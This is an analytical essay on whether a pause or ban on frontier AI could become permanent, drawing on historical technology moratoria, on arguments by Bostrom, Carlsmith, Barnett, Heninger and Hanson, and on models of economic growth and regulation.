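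Japan mostly gave up war rather than guns. After the 1630s the shoguns faced no serious military challenge for two centuries, so nobody had much reason to pay for better guns. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1868 Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. This history fits Mokyr's argument well, since military innovation faded and returned with rivalry. But it isn't good evidence that a government can suppress a technology that people badly want, because few people in Tokugawa Japan had any use for a better weapon.

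### China's ships

The second case is Ming China. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions through the Indian Ocean, some of them as far as East Africa, with fleets that no European kingdom could have matched. Then the court stopped the expeditions. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond blamed political unity. One court's decision ended the voyages for all of China, whereas Columbus could try Spain after Portugal turned him down.

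Many historians of China consider this too simple. Zheng He mostly followed routes that merchants already knew, and his purpose was to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. The voyages were also very expensive. Ending them was more like canceling the Apollo moon landings than banning a technology. The Ming did ban private overseas trade, but that ban dates from 1371, before Zheng He first sailed. Smugglers broke it on a large scale, and the court relaxed it in 1567.

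Rivalry worked against the fleet. The Mongols threatened China's northern frontier, and in 1449 they captured the emperor. The court needed its money for soldiers, horses and walls, and oceangoing ships were no help against cavalry. A rival gives a government reason to keep technologies that are useful against that rival, and possibly to drop others.

Foreign navies eventually forced a change in both China and Japan. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, a decade before American ships reached Japan. Under a worldwide ban, there would be no outsiders to force such a change.

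### A ban with nobody outside it

Bostrom compares three kinds of AI pause, which leave very different amounts of competition. In the first, which resembles Alexander's surgical pause, the leading developer stops for extra safety work until a competitor catches up. The competitor might agree to stop too, but the pause becomes harder to extend as more developers reach the same level. Bostrom likes this kind best, but in early 2026 he estimated that the leader was only a few months ahead.

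The second kind is a moratorium that one government imposes. It can last longer and is more likely to stay in place after it should have ended. If it exempts national security, it could push AI work into secret military projects. Bostrom also worries that leaders could use those projects to seize power at home. But companies in other countries can continue developing AI, so the moratorium becomes harder to maintain as they pull ahead.

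The third is an international prohibition. If it covered every new frontier system and inspectors could verify compliance, it might avoid the danger of secret military projects. It would also be the most likely of the three to become permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere and countries would feel little competitive pressure to end the ban. A loosely enforced treaty would avoid this problem but leave development to the least cooperative governments and to members that cheat.

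A strict treaty would also replace the ten independent decisions in the earlier example with one, made under whatever voting rule the members had adopted. Bostrom mentions a more limited alternative. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two governments could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centers were idle. Other countries could still catch up.

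### Convergence without a treaty

Governments may also act together without any treaty. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asks why one country's regulations can kill a technology when dozens of others could profit by allowing it. He thinks that influential people around the world talk to one another and reach a consensus, which regulators everywhere then feel pressure to follow. A regulator who departs from it will get far more blame if something goes wrong. Since only a few countries can use a new technology at first, they set the standards, which later regulators are reluctant to relax.

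Hanson's examples include aircraft, radio frequencies and human cloning, which many people had expected China to allow. He notes that in early 2020, health authorities in most countries dropped their usual approach to epidemics at about the same time and adopted lockdowns and masks. He doubts they had all just discovered the best policy, because no strong new evidence had appeared.

However, Hanson chose cases that fit his argument. European governments rejected genetically modified crops that farmers in North and South America planted widely, and Britain legalized a mitochondrial treatment that the United States still blocks. Hanson also listed deliberately infecting volunteers with Covid as an idea that had been rejected everywhere, but British researchers began such an experiment in March 2021. Countries seem most likely to adopt the same policy when each would gain little by going its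 own way, as with cloning, but frontier AI could bring a country much larger gains.

Even where Hanson is right, his account better explains how a ban could spread than how it could become permanent. He observes that policy varies far more over time than between countries, because elites sometimes change their minds. The recent run of nuclear reversals fits that pattern. A worldwide consensus against a technology could last for decades and then collapse in many countries within a few years.

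Business competition is less likely to end a ban. Hanson (2026), in *Why Excess Regulation*, argues that governments adapt more slowly than companies but have much more influence over companies than the reverse. When companies push back, people often condemn it as corruption. Hanson asserts, without showing, that most specific regulations do more harm than good, and the same barrier to corporate influence also keeps polluters from writing the rules on pollution. If he is right about the imbalance of influence, the pressure to lift a ban has to come mainly from other governments.

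A world government would face no such pressure, but it might not last. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he has long worried that a world government might decay or stop people from settling space. He doesn't think the danger is immediate, because existing forms of government seem to become less competent as they grow, and a world government would face a lot of resistance. He is more worried about futarchy, a system he invented in which betting markets predict which policies would best achieve goals that people have chosen. If futarchy worked well enough to run the world, and its goal was to preserve itself for as long as possible, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging.

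### How long could a ban on frontier AI hold?

Competition can end an AI ban only if somebody who ignores it can catch up. Better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given result takes. If the amount needed halves every *H* months, an actor with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power reaches a paused leader's level after

t = H × log₂(1/f)

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that *H* is about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6 halvings, or 4.4 years.

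That estimate covers language models released up to 2023, so it may not describe progress in 2026. AI systems that help with research could shorten the halving time. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from methods that save the most computing power at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If so, an actor with little computing power would take longer to catch up than the formula implies.

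A ban would probably slow progress too, as people and money left the field. Suppose research effort fell to a tenth of its previous level. If progress is proportional to effort, *H* rises from 8 months to 80. If it falls only with the square root of effort, because the most promising ideas get attention first, *H* rises to about 25. The time needed to catch up would then vary a great deal:

| Computing power needed halves every | With 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
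| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 25 months | 6.9 years | 14 years |
| 80 months | 22 years | 44 years |

These are the times needed to reach the level at which the leader stopped, which may not be dangerous. If a dangerous system would take 100 times as much computing power as the best system at the start of the pause, then with *H* at eight months, an actor with 1% of the leader's computing power would need nearly nine years to build it, compared with 4.4 years to reach the leader's level. A ban therefore gives more time if it begins well before the danger point than if it begins just short of it.

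Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips with very specialized equipment, so governments have something physical to control. They would find it much harder to verify that a rival had stopped looking for better methods. Each government might continue in secret because it expects the others to, which would restart the race on a smaller scale. For this reason, Carlsmith doubts that a ban could last for decades. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but that humanity won't really have that option because any restraint will be too imperfect.

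### Does a long ban need a police state?

Barnett argues that a long ban would either fail, as Carlsmith expects, or need a global police state. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive because a small country can gain so much by becoming one, even though most governments would like to get rid of them. He thinks a country that broke an AI ban might within a decade be richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments might have to go to war with countries that refused to join the ban.

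The comparison with tax havens has become a little less discouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, and dozens have since put it into law. But the United States later won its own companies an exemption from much of the tax, as Barnett would predict of a powerful country.

Barnett also expects the computing power for dangerous AI to become cheap. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the human brain's computing power is about 10^15 operations per second. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations. Barnett thinks that this could eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability, and in 2023 it cost about $1 million. He calculates that even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling costs might cancel the increase within a decade. This assumes that chips would keep getting cheaper at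 their historical rate. Chip prices have fallen because a huge industry sells billions of chips and invests in the next generation, and a ban severe enough to raise prices elevenfold would probably damage that industry.

How much surveillance a ban requires depends heavily on how fast AI methods improve. To keep everyone below a given level of AI, a government has to keep lowering the amount of computing power that people may use without permission. If the computing power needed to reach that level halves every eight months, a limit that starts at 100,000 chips falls to three chips after ten years, and inspectors would have to watch private homes. If it halves every 25 months, the limit after ten years is still about 3,600 chips, and inspectors can concentrate on data centers. So a ban that slowed research would need much less policing. Barnett replies that slowing research would itself require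 a worldwide authority to suppress ordinary scientific publication. Carlsmith, too, finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much more frightening than controls on chips.

Barnett doubts that the damage would end with the ban. Decades after reunification, East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, which he attributes to communist rule. He thinks a culture of surveillance and distrust could likewise persist after AI development resumes.

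Heninger replies that ordinary institutions have held back several technologies for about fifty years, including the cloning of soldiers and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, without a police state. He thinks Barnett overestimates how easily research can move. Innovation in most industries comes from a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and when regulators destroy one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Countries that flout international rules tend to be bad places to do new research, though they can copy what others have invented. India, Pakistan and North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons outside the main treaty against their spread, but Heninger judges their arsenals similar to those the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s.

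Most of the technologies on Heninger's list offered a country much less than AI might. He acknowledges this, and also that people can do AI research remotely and copy a finished system as software. He answers that governments can't be sure AI will deliver what its developers promise, since the promoters of every new technology make large claims. That argument was more persuasive in 2023, when he made it, than it is today, when governments treat frontier AI as a strategic asset.

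His examples also include a serious failure. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge program to develop them. This doesn't fit Barnett's dilemma very well, because the ban didn't collapse and nobody set up a world police force, yet one of the treaty's most powerful members was cheating. An AI ban could similarly survive in law and slow most developers while a few governments carried on, in which case it wouldn't halt AI permanently or provide much protection.

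The disagreement is mostly about very long periods. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that increasingly strict regulation within existing institutions might hold AI back for fifty years, but that a thousand would require something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would do any better over a thousand years. To last that long, an institution has to persuade each new generation, including the people who run it, that it is worth keeping. The Soviet Union had informers, closed borders and an enormous army, but lasted only 69 years. However, its citizens could compare their lives with life in richer, freer countries, which the subjects of a world police state couldn't do.

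## From a halt in one field to general stagnation

Heninger thinks many people who fear a permanent halt to frontier AI are wrong to assume that progress in other fields would stop too.

### The boring future

Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not complete another newly started nuclear plant until 2023. Given the hopes for nuclear power at the time, the listener might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. But American output per person roughly doubled over those 45 years, because other industries kept advancing. Heninger accepts that restricting nuclear power probably slowed growth somewhat. He expects that a world without advanced AI would similarly grow more slowly, but that the typical person would still be much richer in a hundred years. Among the other fields that could drive progress, he is most excited about fusion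 and space settlement.

He suspects that people around San Francisco overrate AI because they live among software companies, as people in Detroit in 1950 would have overrated cars. The information sector, which includes traditional media, makes up only about 5.5% of the American economy.

But a sector's size is a poor guide to its contribution to growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American GDP, yet accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Furman argued that without the boom in data centers, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have led other companies to invest more, making up for some of the lost growth.

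Heninger's examples also have a selection problem. Utilities that didn't build reactors could burn coal or gas, and their customers hardly noticed the difference. AI may be more like electricity, which most later industries came to depend on. Some opponents of a pause compare stopping AI now to stopping electricity in 1880, and say the comparison will become more accurate as AI accounts for more of the world's growth.

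Economic historians have estimated what a country would lose without a major technology. In 1964 Robert Fogel estimated that American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower without railroads, because canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg have since estimated that productivity would have been about a quarter lower. Even with the larger loss, the country would have been poorer but would have kept growing.

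Unlike railroads, AI does research. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labor would make growth at least ten times faster, so a ban could mean giving up an enormous amount of wealth. But losing that speedup wouldn't itself cause stagnation. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year without AI would still grow by 2% a year under a ban. For growth to stop, the ban would have to damage other fields, or growth would already have to be running out for some other reason.

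### How an AI ban could reach other fields

Limits on chips would do the most direct damage to other fields. Scientists simulate climates and molecules on the same chips that train AI, and robot makers use them to train machines in virtual worlds before trying them in the real world. If a government restricted the supply, these users would pay more or need permission. Heninger expects governments to manage this, since they already regulate many materials under rules that depend on how the material is used.

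A ban affects more users other than AI developers as better AI methods force governments to lower the limit on unlicensed chips. Frontier, an American supercomputer that scientists use for research on climate, fusion and materials, has about 38,000 graphics chips. If the limit stayed in the thousands, Frontier would need a license, but a government could easily inspect it. If the limit fell to three chips, a biology laboratory would need a license for an ordinary server.

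*Pause For Thought* extends this until governments permit only the machines of 1990, and then perhaps only punch cards. A ban that broad could cripple the whole economy. But the broader a ban is, the more people have a reason to end it, so a very broad ban is less likely to be permanent than a narrower one.

Limits on algorithm research could cause harm that is harder to see. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, relies on a version of the method language models use to relate words in a text to one another. A law against developing better methods for language models could therefore slow biology too, unless officials could tell which papers mattered only for proteins. Some proposed AI agreements would restrict both chips and algorithm research.

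Governments might also copy the ban in other fields. If they had stopped AI because it might be catastrophic, campaigners could demand the same for synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Joy hoped bans would spread this way, and there is some evidence that weapons bans do. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons preceded treaties on chemical weapons in 1993, landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But these bans covered only weapons, and five European countries that border Russia weakened the landmine treaty by leaving it between December 2025 and February 2026.

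Civilian restrictions have also spread mostly to closely related technologies. Europe's law on genetically modified crops came to cover gene-edited ones, and the American rider on embryo editing also blocked mitochondrial treatment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began with eight chemicals and now covers about a hundred. In 2016 its members extended it to a family of substitutes that don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. People can still buy refrigerators because manufacturers found other chemicals. There is no clear case of a ban on one civilian technology leading governments to ban an unrelated one. However, AI is related to an unusually large number of technologies, since so many fields now use some form of it.

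### Does regulation slow the whole economy?

Rules can slow growth without forbidding anything. If an AI ban made governments more cautious in general, they might add paperwork and delays everywhere. Economists' estimates of how much regulation of all kinds holds back an economy differ by a factor of twenty.

The highest estimate is based on the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every American federal regulation in force and grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. In a draft of *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, Dawson and Seater (2008) fitted an equation that related the page count and tax rates to output, then calculated how the economy would have grown if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. They estimated that the added regulation had cut growth by about one percentage point a year. In the version published in 2013, the figure was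 two points. The John Locke Foundation's *How big is big?* quotes the implication that, without the added regulation, American GDP would have been $53.9 trillion in 2011 instead of $15.1 trillion.

"Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth" (2013), which measures regulation by counting pages in the US Code of Federal Regulations, estimates that US GDP in 2011 would have been about $54 trillion instead of $15 trillion if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. This is hard to believe, because it comes to more than $170,000 per person, far above what any large country had achieved under any set of rules. Page counts also treat a rule that bans a product as equal to a rule of the same length that defines a form. And since the code grew in nearly every year, the effect of its growth is hard to separate from that of other long trends, such as the move from manufacturing to services.

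The estimates also change a good deal with the data. *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson, 2020) added eleven years and found that the average effect on productivity growth fell from almost two points to one. In the earlier version, the drag from regulation eased during the slowdown of the 1970s, but in the new one it got worse. Dawson acknowledges the risk of overfitting, in which an equation with too many adjustable parts matches accidents in the data. The earlier productivity equation had 23 such parts and only 57 years of data, while the new one has 15 parts and 68 years.

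Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used a better measure in a 2020 study. Their data came from software that counts words such as "must" and "shall" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each rule affects. They put these counts into a model in which regulation changes how much companies invest in new knowledge. They calculated that if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have grown 0.8 percentage points faster each year and been about 25% larger by 2012.

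The White House quoted this figure in 2017, when the study was still a working paper. In Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* (2017), the economist Menzie Chinn pointed out that GDP stayed within the model's 90% confidence band until 2008, when it fell out during a severe recession. This suggests that the model couldn't handle recessions. Chinn also noted that some industries would have invested less without the added rules, and that the quality of regulation may matter as much as the quantity.

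Other tests have found no effect. *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2017) used the same word counts and concluded that rising federal regulation can't explain why Americans start fewer businesses and change jobs less often than they used to. *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) describes a study by Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey that found no link between regulators' budgets and the growth of GDP or jobs. Budgets are a crude measure too, since a rule that costs little to administer can be very expensive to obey.

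The most convincing study looks at a much smaller question. French companies face extra labor rules once they have 50 employees, such as having to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that companies just below this size were unusually unlikely to file patents. When foreign demand for their products rose, most companies responded by inventing more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it.

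Comparing companies on either side of a threshold avoids most of the problems with national trends, but Aghion and colleagues needed a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The model implies that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules reduced patents for incremental improvements but not for radical inventions. A company that expected to cross the threshold anyway had reason to try for something big. An earlier comparison of countries had found the reverse, with strict labor laws discouraging radical inventions but not incremental ones.

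Losing a tenth of a point of annual growth makes an economy about 10% smaller after a century, and losing 0.8 points makes it less than half the size it would have been. Both losses would be serious, but neither is stagnation. On the French estimate, it would take about seventeen such burdens to stop growth, if their effects simply added up. Even if the two-point estimate is right, American output still grew by more than 3% a year while those pages accumulated. None of these studies tests whether a ban on one technology makes governments regulate others more.

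### If ideas come from people

A narrow ban could also end general progress by blocking the solution to a different problem. In most modern theories of growth, living standards rise because people find new ideas, and each idea can benefit everyone. A larger population finds more ideas. Jones (2022) asks in *The End of Economic Growth?* what happens when the population shrinks.

Population decline is a realistic possibility. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, and rich countries average about 1.7. At 1.5 births per woman, a population eventually shrinks by about 1% a year. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, but China, Japan and much of Europe, which do a large share of the world's research, are shrinking or soon will be.

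In a simple version of the model, three things determine how far knowledge can still grow. The first is its present growth rate, *g*. The second is the rate at which the population declines, *η*, assuming that research declines with it. The third, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 3, then once knowledge has doubled, the same number of researchers increase it at only an eighth of the earlier rate. Knowledge eventually levels off at

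(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times its present level. With *g* and *η* both at 1% and *β* at 3, that is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. People would end up about 60% richer than they are today, and then get no richer.

The limit exists because a shrinking population does only a finite amount of research. If research falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to a hundred years of work at today's rate. So the population would never quite reach the level of knowledge that a stable population would reach in a century.

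Jones takes *β* from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find in many fields. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips, for instance, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The ceiling is 1.9 times today's level under a different reading of the same evidence, and would be about 2.7 times if ideas didn't get harder to find at all.

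Growth would fade gradually. Jones reports that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, but his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. At 1%, it gives 49 to 73 years.

He also finds that society could wait too long to respond. Parents in his model have too few children because they ignore the ideas those children would contribute to everyone else. A government could correct this by subsidizing births, and if it acted early, population and living standards would both grow forever. But as knowledge accumulates and the population falls, each additional person adds less to what is already known. Once productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year, the population keeps shrinking even under the best policy in the model. In the simple version above, growth would reach that point after about 118 years.

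This is the closest the debate comes to a mechanism for permanent stagnation. But the trap depends on what people in the model want. They could have more children but choose not to because the benefit no longer seems worth the effort. People who cared more about the distant future, or who liked large families, would escape it.

An AI ban would contribute to general stagnation only by preventing AI from replacing the researchers lost to population decline, and it would have to last a very long time. If the world's population peaked in the 2080s and then shrank by 1% a year, 3.8 billion people would be left a century later, about as many as in the early 1970s, when researchers developed the microprocessor and gene splicing. They could lift the ban and resume AI development, provided they still had the skills and the chip factories.

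### What would raise or remove the ceiling

A recovery in births would remove the risk that a shrinking population leads to stagnation. Even if the population only stopped shrinking, knowledge could grow without limit, although more and more slowly. The recovery needn't happen everywhere. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group like this made up 1% of a population and grew by 3% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, it would be the majority after about 115 years, provided the children stayed in the group and kept having large families. Many children leave such groups, and a traditional community may not produce many scientists, so the population might recover before research did. Jones adds that medicine could eventually lower death rates so far that the population would grow even with few births.

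Making better use of the people who already exist would help growth for a while. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on the talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out of invention. It also cites his estimate that about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources, such as longer schooling, which can't keep increasing forever. If that is right, growth will probably slow with or without an AI ban, and people could easily blame the ban for the slowdown.

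Alexander thinks genetic enhancement is the only technology besides AI that could change the outlook this much, and that it would be even easier to ban. Choosing or editing embryos for intelligence might make each generation better at research. If the population shrank by 1% a year, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, so the average person would have to become 35% more productive at research every generation to compensate. A single improvement would raise the ceiling but not remove it. Most countries with a policy on starting pregnancies with edited embryos already forbid it. Restraints on AI and genetic enhancement could therefore together block both technical ways out of stagnation, even if each seems harmless separately.

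### Growth with AI frozen where it is

A ban on stronger AI could still let people use the AI they already have. Most companies have barely begun to reorganize their work around it, and this can take decades. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories got their big productivity gains in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned buildings and machinery around electric motors.

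Estimates of what existing AI could add vary widely. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without help. Anthropic calculated that if everyone adopted current models over the next decade, annual American productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points. In January 2026 it reduced this to about one point because the models sometimes fail. That would leave productivity about 10% higher after ten years. Anthropic sells these models, and its calculation left out the time people spend checking the results. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected generative AI to make the American economy only 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, even though it assumed the tools would keep improving.

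Models have improved a great deal since then, so a freeze in late 2026 would leave people with more capable AI than either estimate assumed. One participant in an online debate about a pause expected economic growth of more than 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because engineers would still be putting existing AI into robots. An opponent doubted this and pointed out that a limit on chips would slow the robots too.

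In the very long run, how much AI adds to research matters most. AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, and more than three million researchers had used its predictions by late 2025, so a system can stay useful to science long after its developers finish it. Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers and reported in Nature in January 2026 that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't. This difference overstates AI's effect if the most productive scientists were also the first to adopt it. Hao's team also found that science as a whole covered a slightly narrower range of topics, as researchers moved to subjects with plenty of data.

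Jones's model shows what a lasting boost of this kind would do. The table gives the level of knowledge compared with today's, with *β* at 3 and growth starting at 1% a year before any help from AI:

| Case | After 100 years | After 300 years | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population falls 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| The same, and AI doubles each researcher's output | 1.69 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
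| The same, and AI multiplies it by ten | 2.71 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Population falls 1% a year for a century, then holds steady | 1.43 | 1.72 | none |
| Population holds steady from now on | 1.59 | 2.15 | none |

Even a tenfold boost only postpones the end of growth, because a human researcher still has to use the AI. If AI systems could do research from start to finish without people, the amount of research would instead depend on the number of copies running, and companies can run more copies of a frozen model by building more chips. If the number of copies grew by 3% a year, knowledge would eventually grow by 1% a year for as long as the copies kept growing at that rate, no matter how far the human population fell.

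Under those conditions, a ban on stronger models would not end progress, but a permanent cap on the total number of chips could. The copies would also need laboratories for experiments, and a shrinking population would have to keep the chip factories running or automate them.

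## What past moratoria show when taken together

Barnett divided past moratoria into two groups. The first group, which soon ended, included the 1974 pause on gene splicing, a 2014 American pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and a 2013 FDA order against a company selling genetic health tests. The second group, which became indefinite bans, included the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he saw as leading to the 1963 treaty, and the bans on cloning people and editing embryos. He thought it unclear whether anyone would ever lift those bans, unless they became impossible to enforce.

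Some of these cases fit. The FDA told 23andMe to stop selling reports on its customers' health risks, then let the first of its tests back on the market in 2015 after the company produced evidence that they were accurate. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing fits badly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb in history. The Americans resumed two weeks after the Soviets, and 1962 became the busiest year of testing ever. The 1963 treaty was a new agreement that followed the moratorium's collapse. It left underground tests legal, and most American tests took place after it.

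### American limits on research funding

The 2014 pause on virus experiments now belongs in a different group than it did when Barnett wrote. It covered gain-of-function research, which alters a virus or other germ so that it spreads more easily, infects new hosts or causes worse disease. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. About 40 flu researchers then agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but they ended up stopping for a year. In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and that October the government suspended funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the suspension on December 19, 2017, the day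 the health department published a procedure for reviewing these projects.

The pause was incomplete from the start. It first stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. Reason (2025) reports that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and that the panel that reviewed experiments after 2017 saw only a handful and allowed almost all of them. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the Wuhan work, denied that it met the official definition of gain-of-function research.

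Many Americans suspected that the Covid pandemic had begun in the Wuhan laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* summarizes the new policy, which prohibits federal funding for such work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials planned to implement it in mid-November 2026 and to explore rules for privately funded research. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the prohibited categories are broad enough to hinder the response to outbreaks.

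A three-year pause has returned as a broader prohibition more than eight years after it ended. This is weak evidence of a ratchet, because a pandemic in the intervening years had given people a new reason to worry.

Research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue, followed a similar course for different reasons. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Congress passed bills to relax the restriction in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both. Scientists continued the work with private money, with $3 billion that California had agreed to borrow, or in other countries. *Executive Order 13505* (2009) removed the restriction seven weeks after Barack Obama took office.

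The order did not change an older rule, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. Since 1996, this paragraph in the annual budget has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Like the rider on embryo editing, it expires every year and Congress renews it. It still applies, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The amendment has now lasted 30 years through annual renewals, while the restriction the order lifted lasted under eight years even though it had no end date.

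In January 2026 the NIH paused its review of new embryonic stem cell lines while it studies whether other methods can replace them (NIH 2026). Researchers can still use the 503 lines it has already approved. The immediate effect is small, since the NIH had approved no new line since December 2023 and scientists increasingly use adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. The international stem-cell society objected that new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed," because federal money already can't pay for that.

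Funding for research on human fetal tissue has stopped and resumed depending on who was president. The Reagan administration suspended funding for transplant research in 1988, the next administration made the suspension indefinite, and Bill Clinton lifted it two days after taking office in 1993. Scientific American reports that in 2020, under the first Trump administration, a review board rejected almost every proposal to use fetal tissue. The Biden administration reversed the restrictions in 2021. On January 22, 2026, NIH (2026) announced that it would no longer fund research with tissue from elective abortions. It justified the decision partly by saying that few projects still used the tissue, a decline that Scientific American attributes to the earlier restrictions. The restrictions therefore work as a kind of ratchet, because each round leaves fewer scientists to object to the next.

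### Supersonic flight

For 52 years American law prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. The ban took effect in 1973, before any supersonic airliner had entered service. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, had to earn its revenue on ocean routes, and airlines flew only 14 of them before retiring the last in 2003.

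The US ban on supersonic flight over land limited speed instead of noise, so it applied to quiet planes as well as loud ones, even though noise was the reason for the ban. Engineers could get permission for test flights, and NASA showed in 2003 that reshaping a plane's nose could soften the boom. But manufacturers had little reason to build a quiet supersonic airliner that couldn't legally fly from New York to Los Angeles at supersonic speed.

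In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test jet faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to replace its ban on civil supersonic flight over land with noise standards. No supersonic airliner is in service. It is hard to say how much the ban delayed one, because Concorde also burned enormous amounts of fuel and airlines have mostly preferred cheaper seats to faster ones. Air travel as a whole grew many times over while the ban was in force.

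### Leaving weapons treaties

The treaty against antipersonnel landmines took effect in 1999, and for more than two decades no country left it. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines along much of the front. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine can't legally leave during a war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations.

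In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

The countries that left the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions had come to think they might need these weapons, and Russia had never joined either treaty. No new evidence had emerged about how the weapons harm civilians. About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty and more than 110 in the cluster munitions treaty, most of them far from any front line. The withdrawals show that a treaty can hold for decades among countries with little use for a weapon and then fail among the few that suddenly want it. More countries would be tempted to pursue frontier AI, even without an invasion to alarm them.

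### Nuclear testing and human cloning

The strongest example of a temporary pause that lasted is the American moratorium on nuclear explosions. In autumn 1992 Congress suspended testing for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests before a ban that would begin in late 1996, but President Clinton extended the moratorium several times instead, and in 1996 he signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never taken effect, but the United States has not exploded a warhead in the 34 years since September 23, 1992.

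The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted mainly because it suited the United States, and legal inertia explains little of it. Under the 1992 law, the ban would lapse if another country tested after September 1996. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, so that law has not prevented any president since then from resuming tests. But the United States could already check its warheads without explosions, and a new round of testing would have helped China, which had conducted only 45 tests, more than the United States. In October 2025 Trump said that testing would resume, but his energy secretary explained that the planned tests involved no nuclear explosion.

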